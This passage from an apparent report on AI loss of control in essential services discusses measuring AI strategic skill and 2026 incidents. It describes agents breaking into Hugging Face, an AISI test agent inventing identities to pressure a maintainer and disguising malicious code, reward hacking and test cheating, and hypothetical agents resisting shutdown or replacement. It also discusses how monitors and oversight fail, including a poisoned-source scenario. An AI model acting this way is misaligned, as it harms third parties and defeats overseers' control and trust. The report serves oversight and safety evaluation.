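In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

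These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither group's effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation with a control-room agent would therefore probably not change a manager's mind permanently. But the agent can raise the subject again every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

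Barak and Edelman doubted that AI would become superhuman at manipulation. In the experiments, AI beat very good human persuaders by a few points, which falls far short of being able to persuade anyone of anything. The participants were paid strangers with little at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better against AI, and that AI might not outperform persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The agent's standing with the staff therefore matters as much as its eloquence, since a manager who has followed its advice for years may trust it more than she trusts the new inspector.

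Social skill also includes delegating work and building coalitions, which one chat with a stranger can't measure. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recounts how hundreds of AI agents coordinated the July 2026 attack on the AI repository Hugging Face. This suggests that AI agents can organise one another, but organising people who have their own interests is a different problem.

### Task length and the METR graph

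The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, devised. People often read it as a measure of how long AI can carry out a plan. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects that reading and explains the calculation:

1. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks, and records how long they take.
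2. It gives each AI agent the same tasks, usually six times each.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p(t)*, on a task that takes an expert a time *t*.
4. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p(t)* = 0.5.

A two-hour horizon means that the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours. The agent may finish in twenty minutes. The experts are new to the work, so METR compares the agent with a freelancer on their first day rather than an employee who knows the system.

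The horizon has grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The second figure is very uncertain, with METR's range running from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR was running out of tasks that the most capable agents fail, which it needs to find where they start to fail. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

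METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse when the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

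A longer time horizon doesn't imply more strategic capacity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. None involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. Strategy consists largely of dealing with those conditions. Ten minutes with a suspicious safety inspector may demand more strategic skill than the equivalent of a week spent repairing a program, because no opponent wants the program to stay broken.

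Even on technical work, AI agents seem to manage only much shorter tasks outside the tests. In September 2026 OpenAI published data on the tasks that its own researchers give to AI agents. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, used these data to calculate that agents succeeded without human help 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Extending METR's trend gave about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released that summer. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* updated the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and calculated about nine minutes for Google.

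OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more favourable interpretation of the same kind of data. It reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, and that agents were taking on more complex work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These findings are compatible, because an agent that completes a day's work after one correction is very useful to its employer even though it hasn't done the work alone.

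Naam cautions that the research tasks and METR's tasks are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figures are also flawed, because an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and the results exclude cases where it was unsure. Still, unaided work is the more relevant standard for loss of control, because an agent working against the staff can't ask them to correct its plan, though it might ask a contractor who doesn't know what the plan is for.

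### Running a business

A better test of planning gives an agent some money and a long time to use it. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each job is easy, but the agent has to keep doing such jobs sensibly. Performance often deteriorated over long runs. Backlund and Petersson also noted that acquiring capital and managing resources could serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones, which makes their simulation a rare direct test of the third part of strategic capacity.

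Later simulations are harder. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and its Arena version puts several agents in competition, each with its own vending machine. Others simulate a supermarket, or up to four online shops that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the idea to vending operations at several sites. It explains that such simulations need to measure more than final profit, because an agent could profit from good long-term planning or from one lucky price that it never changed.

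Developers have also let AI agents manage real businesses. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a café and a shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and calls such odd experiments the best available attempts to measure how AI copes with messy work. In these tests, suppliers can refuse to deliver and employees can quit. But a single café, with no matching café run by a human for comparison, can reveal an AI manager's weaknesses more easily than it can establish how skilled the manager is.

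An AI system that acquires money benefits strategically only if it can spend it well. METR tested this ability by measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person get equal value for money. On smaller budgets, the AI gets better value. The task came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved speed by about 1% and 1.5%, while two older ones made no real progress.

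In that contest, a larger budget would have helped the people more than the AI. But the models started from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, so easy gains were scarce, and more recent models might do better. A control-room agent with its own budget might find plenty of easier ways to benefit from spending it, such as buying a consultant's report that recommends closing the manual control desk.

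### How test results mislead

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time isn't reliability. METR's own figures support him. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the 16-hour warning, had an 80% horizon of only about three hours. Reliability matters more as plans get longer, since five independent steps that each succeed 50% of the time will all succeed only about 3% of the time.

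An agent trying to escape control may not need to be reliable, though. If it can make five independent attempts and needs only one success, the same 50% gives it a 97% chance. A service that logs and investigates every odd order might stop the agent after its first failure, whereas an agent in a poorly monitored control room could keep trying. Evaluators therefore have to report, alongside a test result, how many attempts the agent could make in that service before somebody stepped in.

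Cheating also makes strategic capacity harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a secret test, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these runs that the estimate meant little. Counting them as failures makes the model look weak at programming, but getting around a test is arguably better evidence of strategic skill than solving the task.

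A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this was becoming more common, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. A low score may therefore understate what a model can do. High scores are harder to fake, so these tests are better at showing that a skill exists than at showing that it doesn't.

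Simulated opponents can make an agent look stronger than it is. A person who discovers that a supplier has lied might check the next invoice and warn other buyers, but a simulated opponent does only what its designer or underlying model provides for. Agents in a competition such as the Vending-Bench Arena respond to one another, but they may share the same blind spots if they run on similar models. Crisis and negotiation games come closer to testing strategy because a player has to predict, bargain and plan at the same time. However, their rules usually fix the players and their available moves in advance, while real strategists often win by changing one or the other.

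Strategic capacity also requires combining these skills, which a system that forecasts, persuades and programs well can't necessarily do. The top forecasting systems are specialised, while the persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments were general models following a prescribed strategy. A strategic system would have to notice when a forecast gave it reason to talk to someone, judge whom to approach, and drop the plan if the conversation went badly. METR's results on judgement suggest that current models are weakest at this.

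The most informative test for a particular service would be a long exercise in a copy of it. An electricity company could run a simulated control room for several weeks, with real operators, a budget, and the same permissions and message channels that the agent has at work. The testers would secretly instruct the agent to keep itself running past a planned shutdown, and an inspector with her own AI tools would try to carry out the shutdown. A skilled person would also play the agent's part, for comparison. The agent needs the secret instruction because the exercise is meant to measure what it could do if it tried, not whether it would try.

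### Which skills AI has shown

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, though the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Since then, AI has won the Metaculus Cup, most of the persuasion results have appeared, and the Hugging Face attack has occurred. These events don't refute the judgement, which concerned all the necessary capabilities together, but the judgement needs checking against newer systems.

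A measurement of an AI system's strategic capacity may go out of date faster than the previous one did. METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this estimate may exaggerate real progress because it rests on tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most useful.

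| Skill | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forecasting public events | Shown, at about the level of the best people |
| Forecasting the effects of one's own actions | Partial, and apparently below the best people |
| Persuading strangers by text | Shown, above the experts tested |
| Persuading colleagues over years, or building a coalition of people | Largely untested |
| Completing long technical tasks with checkable answers | Shown, though with frequent failures |
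| Gathering and using resources over long periods | Partial, mostly from simulations |
| Combining these skills against people who adapt | Untested in anything like a working service |

There is therefore good evidence that some AI systems have, or will have, particular strategic skills, but it is unproven that any has or will have the full set of skills that make up strategic capacity. A company deciding what to let an agent do needn't wait for that proof, because an agent that can out-argue the safety inspector already weakens one of the checks on it, even if it couldn't run a vending machine for a year.

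## How to judge whether a system will act outside its authority

Claim 2 is that some strategically capable systems will act outside their authority. Tests of skill can't show whether this is true, because a control-room agent that could out-argue the safety inspector might never try to. Before 2025, most of the evidence came from laboratory studies in which researchers tempted a model to cheat or deceive. In the summer of 2026, AI agents undergoing tests attacked real organisations that had no part in those tests, and the organisations running the agents published detailed accounts.

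### Three explanations of one switching order

Suppose the electricity company forbids its agent to cut off hospitals, and one night the agent cuts off a hospital. There are three possible explanations:

- a mistake: the agent's map wrongly shows a warehouse on that line;
- persistence: the agent has the right map and knows the rule, but its task is to end a blackout by midnight and no permitted order will do it;
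- a goal of its own: the agent cuts the power to distract staff who are about to replace it, although the replacement would end the blackout just as well.

An investigator could separate these explanations by re-running the night in a copy of the control room and changing one thing at a time. If the agent made a mistake, a correct map should prevent it. If a permitted order could end the blackout, or if a manager cancelled the task, a merely persistent agent would have no reason to cut the hospital's line, but an agent with a goal of its own might still do so. A persistent agent also protects its chance of completing the task, so one that gives up that chance is probably after something else, especially if it pursues the same aim in unrelated tasks.

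Concealment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a persistent agent has good reason to hide a forbidden shortcut from anyone who would reject the result. Investigators therefore need to know whom the agent deceived and whether it kept deceiving them after the task ended. The reasoning that current models write out before they act is often the best evidence of whether they understood the rules, though it may omit some of what caused the action.

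Persistence isn't the harmless explanation. On Carlsmith's argument, an agent could resist a shutdown purely in order to finish its work.

### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI repository Hugging Face while the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. *Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes tests of hacking skill at the institute later the same month.

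The September case in the table comes from a lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the allegations, which no court has tested.

| | Hugging Face attack | AISI's tests | OpenAI training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Hacking test with reduced safeguards and, supposedly, no internet access | Hacking test with safeguards deliberately off and internet access allowed | Training, after OpenAI had tightened its security |
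| Scale | About 700 agents, out of tens of thousands launched | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | One agent |
| Dates | 11–13 July | 25–28 July | 20 September |
| Time to detection | Eight days from the start of the break-in | Up to three days | Minutes |
| Harm | Agents ran code on 41 servers and took private code and login credentials | None found | The agent reached an outside chatbot |
| Containment | From 20 July, after the attack had ended | Within about an hour of the alert | About two hours after detection |

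OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face attack. In May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of hacking test but said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected system offline, repaired it and restarted the tests three days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered.

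When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a concerned customer. OpenAI discovered that its own agents might be responsible only after another alert on 19 July. By then the attack was over, and OpenAI hadn't ended it. A large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest on 13 July.

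Finding every copy of the main model took longer still. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work using that family of models, but it found another version six days later. OpenAI was dealing with its own model on its own computers. The same search could be harder in a hospital or a power company, where the supplier might hold the model while the operator holds the logs.

IBTimes UK reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, and that Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' material. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, repairs occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks.

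AISI noticed its own incident sooner, but only through its general security monitoring, because nobody had built monitoring for the test itself. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI concludes that the margin of safety was narrow in several instances and depended on human vigilance.

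At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Evidence from ordinary use is much thinner. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a March study that collected cases "in the wild". One system deleted and archived large numbers of emails against explicit instructions, and another worked around an order not to alter some code. These cases are closer to what a public service would face, but short anecdotes rarely contain enough detail to distinguish a mistake from persistence.

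### What drove the agents

The written reasoning of the agents in the Hugging Face attack contradicts the idea that they misunderstood the rules. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts for such a misunderstanding. They often found agents stating that the behaviour was unintended, and they found no agent concluding that the attack was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, added that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and carried on. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

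Persistence explains much more. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join in the longer they reasoned about a task.

The agents' one large mistake was about how their answers would be checked, not about what they were allowed to do. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, and they could have submitted these and passed. But they believed that an automatic checker would read their records and reject any answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI wasn't using such a checker. Much of their later work, including the break-in, was an attempt to learn about it or deceive it. Wijk and colleagues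 had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it.

Persistence does not explain some of the behaviour well. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. By the test above, this suggests a different goal. However, some of them reasoned that their chance of passing was already close to zero, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and believes they carried this habit into situations where nobody had asked them to cooperate. The most likely explanation is that training had strengthened a habit of helping other agents, and they kept following it when the task no longer justified it.

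OpenAI reviewed the training that contributed to the main model in the attack and found that cheating became more common as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI calls this "reward hacking" and has studied it for a decade.

The transcripts showed little sign of a plan against people. The agents frequently looked for ways around automatic security checks, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, mostly as small tests. But the agents rarely wrote about hiding from humans. Some agents showed restraint, including one that refused to take part and another that abandoned a plan to email a real researcher after a fellow agent objected. None of the agents warned a person, and only three to six considered it in about 1,300 transcripts.

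Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and far too much text to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. This weakens their conclusions, and they write that they can't rule out that the model misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

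AISI's case is less clear. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, which fits the explanation that it was being persistent. But in other runs, an agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also can't tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test. If the agent believed the maintainer was fictional, part of its conduct was a mistake.

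### What "rogue" means

Journalists called both sets of agents "rogue", as in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The word suggests that the agents had a goal of their own, but the evidence for that is weak. AISI preferred "unsanctioned", which means only that nobody had approved the actions.

The choice of word reflects a disagreement about how serious the events were. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, calls them significant losses of control. Vishal Misra, also a computer scientist, and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade see them as trained behaviour and negligent security.

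The charge of negligence is well supported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had given its agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they mustn't do there. The firm also notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt by the developers. That suspicion fits AISI's findings poorly, since AISI doesn't sell AI models.

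Negligence doesn't rule out loss of control. A zoo that leaves a gate open has been careless and has also lost control of the tiger. OpenAI lost control under the practical definition used for essential services, because it couldn't stop an attack that it hadn't noticed. It probably didn't lose control under the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The attack would rank as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, which starts from economic damage.

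Calling a behaviour "trained" does not rule out a goal, because everything these models do comes from training, including any aim they might pursue from one task to the next. It is useful for an operator to know whether a system exceeds its authority only when a task is blocked, or also when there is a permitted way to complete it.

### What each reading predicts in a welfare office

Suppose a welfare office uses an agent to decide every claim within ten days. Some claims depend on medical records in a hospital database that the agent isn't authorized to open.

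If the cause is trained persistence and poor security, the agent will overstep mainly on claims it can't complete properly. It might open the database without permission, or record that it has seen a document it never received. The office could prevent much of this by letting the agent hand back a claim without counting it as a failure, blocking access to the database and checking a sample of decisions. This explanation is still worrying, because public services often set targets that nobody can meet within the rules.

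An agent with a goal of its own would overstep on easy claims as well as hard ones. It might behave differently when staff discussed replacing it, and realistic deadlines wouldn't help much. Tighter security could reduce detected incidents by making the agent more careful to avoid detection, so an improving record would be weak evidence of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research will examine this possibility inside OpenAI, testing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

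Agents' habit of cooperating creates another risk for services that use many copies of one model. If the agents in forty welfare offices could leave notes for one another, one agent's shortcut might reach all forty offices within a day. The offices would then fail together, even if most of the agents would never have found the shortcut alone.

Ordinary software with the same ten-day target would leave the claim unfinished or report an error. It wouldn't invent a doctor and write to the supervisor in his name, the way AISI's agent invented people to pressure a maintainer. That additional harm comes from strategic capacity. How long it continues depends on when the staff notice and whether they can still decide claims without the agent.

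### From a test to a working service

An agent's behavior in a hacking test doesn't show how it will behave in a welfare office. The testers removed safeguards and set tasks that required breaking into software. OpenAI found that restoring the instructions and other settings in its customers' versions could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. Another AI, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own products and calls some of the results preliminary.

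Even a hundredfold reduction in unsanctioned actions may be too small for a busy service. AISI found such actions in about 8% of its runs. A hundredth of that is 0.08%, so a welfare office that gave its agent 5,000 claims a day would face about four incidents daily. This is only an illustration, because the 8% and the hundredfold reduction come from different tests, and ordinary claims should lead to unsanctioned actions much less often than hacking tasks do.

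Few tests reproduce any of the conditions of real service, where an agent may run for years, hold genuine passwords and work with staff who trust it. An agent might behave better in a test than at work because it recognises the test, or worse because it treats the test as fiction. The company would learn most from trials that used the instructions, permissions and deadlines of the real service.

### Counting the runs that went well

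Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how many runs had no incidents, which a list of incidents doesn't show. AISI's figures are unusually good because they include this number. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs (21%) with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 runs (3%) with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. Caution is still needed because the runs weren't fully independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

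A system with no recorded incidents may also still have a substantial incident rate. If the true chance of an incident is *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%, and the uncertainty is far greater for any one of the five models. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one claim in 10,000 leads to an overstep, the welfare office would need to process about 30,000 claims without one.

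The right denominator also depends on the question. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched attacked Hugging Face, which is a few per cent at most. But Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. The low figure describes how often agents ended up in the attack overall. For an operator who plans to let many copies communicate, the high figure is the better guide because it describes what agents did once they were among others that were cheating.

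### When nobody reports anything

The number of published incidents depends on four things:

reports = *N* × *p* × *d* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of runs, *p* is the chance of an overstep in each run, *d* is the share of oversteps that somebody notices, and *s* is the share of noticed oversteps that the organisation discloses. Suppose a welfare office discloses three oversteps from 100,000 claims. If its staff notice a quarter of all oversteps and the office discloses a third of those, the true number of oversteps is 36.

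OpenAI's record illustrates the last two factors. In September it disclosed six incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, including two that it rated critical but hadn't discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). California alleges that by mid-November OpenAI had disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents publicly but more than 80 to investigators. If that is right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents OpenAI knew about. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and nobody outside the company can yet say how many were serious.

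A company that searches hard for cases where its agent exceeded its authority, and publishes all of them, will look worse than one that does neither. So when a power company reports that its agent has never exceeded its authority, a regulator should ask how the company would have detected a violation.

The power company can measure its detection rate. In a copy of the control room, testers can slip 20 forbidden orders into the agent's records without telling the monitoring staff, then count how many the staff find. If the staff find only five, they would probably miss most real forbidden orders of the same kind. The true detection rate could be even lower, because the test orders sit in the records for anyone to see, while a strategic agent might wait for a night when the only person watching is busy with a storm.

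## How to find out what authority AI has in essential services

Claim 3 is that strategically capable AI systems will hold authority in services that people need. Even an agent that ignores its instructions can do only what its passwords, connections and tools allow, so an organisation can check this claim for its own service without knowing how skilled its AI is or how it might misbehave. Stix and colleagues recommend starting with this check for that reason. Experts don't agree on which capabilities, or how much of each, would lead to loss of control, but an operator can look up and change what a system has access to.

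### Six questions about each system

Suppose the electricity company wants to know what authority AI has in its control room. For every AI system there, it should record:

1. what the system does, and in what setting;
2. what it can see;
3. what it can change;
4. who must approve a change before it happens;
5. how fast the change takes effect;
6. what else relies on the system.

Stix and colleagues use "deployment context" to mean a system's task and its setting. The task matters as much as the setting, since software that transcribes old military documents is far less dangerous than software that helps choose military targets. They consider a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably cause severe harm and could easily spread because the service is so complex or leaves so little time to respond. A grid control room meets both conditions. In a few contexts, such as direct control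 of nuclear weapons, they would reject AI whatever the benefits and safeguards.

What a system can change depends on its affordances and permissions. Affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as an email account or the ability to run code. Permissions are the actions somebody has authorised it to take with those means. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction but call affordances "access".

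It's safer to judge authority by affordances than by written permissions, because some of the agents in the 2026 incidents knew that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. If the control-room agent has a working password for the switches, the company should record that the agent can operate them, even if it has been instructed never to use the password. Stix and colleagues also advise considering every action an affordance makes possible. For example, an agent that can manage cloud accounts could give itself more computing power or wider privileges.

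The company should answer the questions from its own logs rather than the supplier's brochure. It could check fifty changes the AI proposed last month to find out who approved each one, how long that person spent on it, and what would have happened if they had refused. Then it can remove any access the task doesn't require, and repeat the check whenever the system or its task changes.

Stix and colleagues concede that tight limits make AI less useful, so competition will push organisations to loosen them. They also warn that a future system might persuade poorly informed staff to give it more access. The person who can grant new permissions should therefore not be someone who talks to the agent all day.

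### Adviser, supervised controller, autonomous controller

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four ways of combining AI with human oversight in critical infrastructure. The distinction they consider crucial is between approving an action and merely supervising it. Three levels of authority follow from their scheme:

- An adviser makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person approves.
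- A supervised controller acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or take over.
- An autonomous controller acts with nobody routinely watching, or too fast for anyone to intervene.

In the remaining arrangement, people set the AI's goals, its limits and the conditions for calling in a human. They can do this at any of the three levels, so it isn't a separate level here.

Sharma and Pursiainen recommend autonomy for jobs such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where people are too slow, provided that engineers build in safeguards. They recommend supervision for steady operation, and approval for high-consequence decisions such as how to restore service after a failure. One agent can therefore work at several levels. It might adjust voltages by itself but need approval to cut off a district, so the company has to assign a level to each kind of action.

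An override makes an AI a supervised controller only if people can use it in time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm

Suppose a wrong order from an AI agent would damage a transformer after 60 seconds. If the operator needs 30 seconds to notice, 45 to decide and 5 to act, she is 20 seconds too late. The agent is therefore an autonomous controller for that order, even if the company classifies it as supervised in its safety manual.

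### An adviser for American airspace

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, began using an AI planning tool around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 10 November it extended the tool to all 22 en-route centres, which manage high-altitude traffic across the country. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* explains who handles the tool's recommendations.

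| Question | Answer for SMART |
|---|---|
| Task and setting | Predicts congestion and recommends routes and departure times |
| What it can see | About 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing |
| What it can change | Nothing directly |
| Who must approve | FAA specialists review each recommendation and send it through the national Command Center to local managers, who accept or reject it |
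| How fast it takes effect | Slowly, since most of the planning happens hours, days or weeks ahead |
| What relies on it | FAA planners and airlines, which share its forecasts |

SMART's role is therefore advisory. Even if a manager approved every recommendation, SMART would control only routes and timetables, and controllers would still be responsible for keeping aircraft apart. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system, which is why the FAA ruled it out as a contributor to a nationwide flight stoppage three days after the expansion.

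SMART predicts traffic and has no evident means of persuading anyone or acquiring resources, so it shows no sign of strategic capacity in this report's sense. *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, 2026) explains that it uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. Some members of Congress worried that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. Hallucination usually means a language model inventing facts, whereas a predictive tool is more likely to forecast badly and, for instance, send too many flights towards a gap between two storms.

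The FAA has used SMART lightly so far. It says the tool rerouted 180 flights between the launch and 10 November, or fewer than four a day, and saved each an average of ten minutes. To judge how independently the managers decide, we would also need to know how many recommendations they rejected.

SMART's role will probably grow. It was first used to reschedule flights cancelled by bad weather, and the FAA plans to use it to coordinate schedules and flight paths before departure, according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. SMART is also part of a larger new system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will replace the FAA's ageing traffic-flow software. Managers at the Command Center will use that system to adjust schedules and flight paths when the skies are congested, the FAA says. One company, Air Space Intelligence, supplies both under a 12-year contract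 and has also made AI software for dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. A defect shared by its products could mislead the FAA and the airlines at the same time, even though neither would have given an AI control of anything.

### How an adviser becomes a controller

Human approval limits an AI only if the person approving has the time and knowledge to disagree. Suppose the control-room adviser makes 40 recommendations an hour and each takes three minutes to check properly, so checking them all would take two hours. If the shift manager can spare 20 minutes, she can check about a sixth of them. If she approves the rest unread, the adviser in practice makes five out of six decisions. In general, staff with *T* minutes to spare can check at most a fraction *T*/(*nm*) of *n* recommendations that take *m* minutes each.

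A lack of knowledge has the same effect. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, imagine an AI assistant in a grid company that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources so that the assistant recommends a dangerous but plausible switching action. The operator is tired of alerts and short of time, and the advice seems to follow procedure, so he accepts it. The attacker has in effect operated the switch, even though the assistant has no permission to switch anything. The scenario is hypothetical, but it depends on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of this bias in work with generative AI.

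Air traffic control has some of these conditions. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA is thousands of certified controllers short and that many work compulsory overtime. The controllers' union had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. Members of Congress wrote that front-line staff had heard about it only days in advance or not at all, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. Officials say they tested the tool in phases and trained employees before the national expansion.

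These accounts may both be true, because they may concern different people. The union represents controllers, whereas specialists and local managers decide whether to use SMART's advice. Whether SMART stays an adviser therefore depends mostly on what those managers know and how much time they have, and also on whether they feel free to refuse its advice. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* mentions reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns about the rapid rollout. The FAA declined to discuss those reports.

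Managers may accept 99% of an AI's recommendations because the advice is excellent or because nobody reads it, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether they are checking the advice. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", exercises that test whether staff depend too much on AI. The electricity company could run one in a simulator by mixing wrong recommendations with good ones. If managers accept eight in ten of the wrong ones, their approval is mostly a formality.

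### Electricity, finance, hospitals, government and defence

In other sectors, published accounts usually describe what organisations use AI for, and more rarely who must approve the result. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* collects many American examples, though most of its evidence comes from other people's reports and surveys. ARI is an advocacy group that wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so it has a reason to stress how much the country relies on AI.

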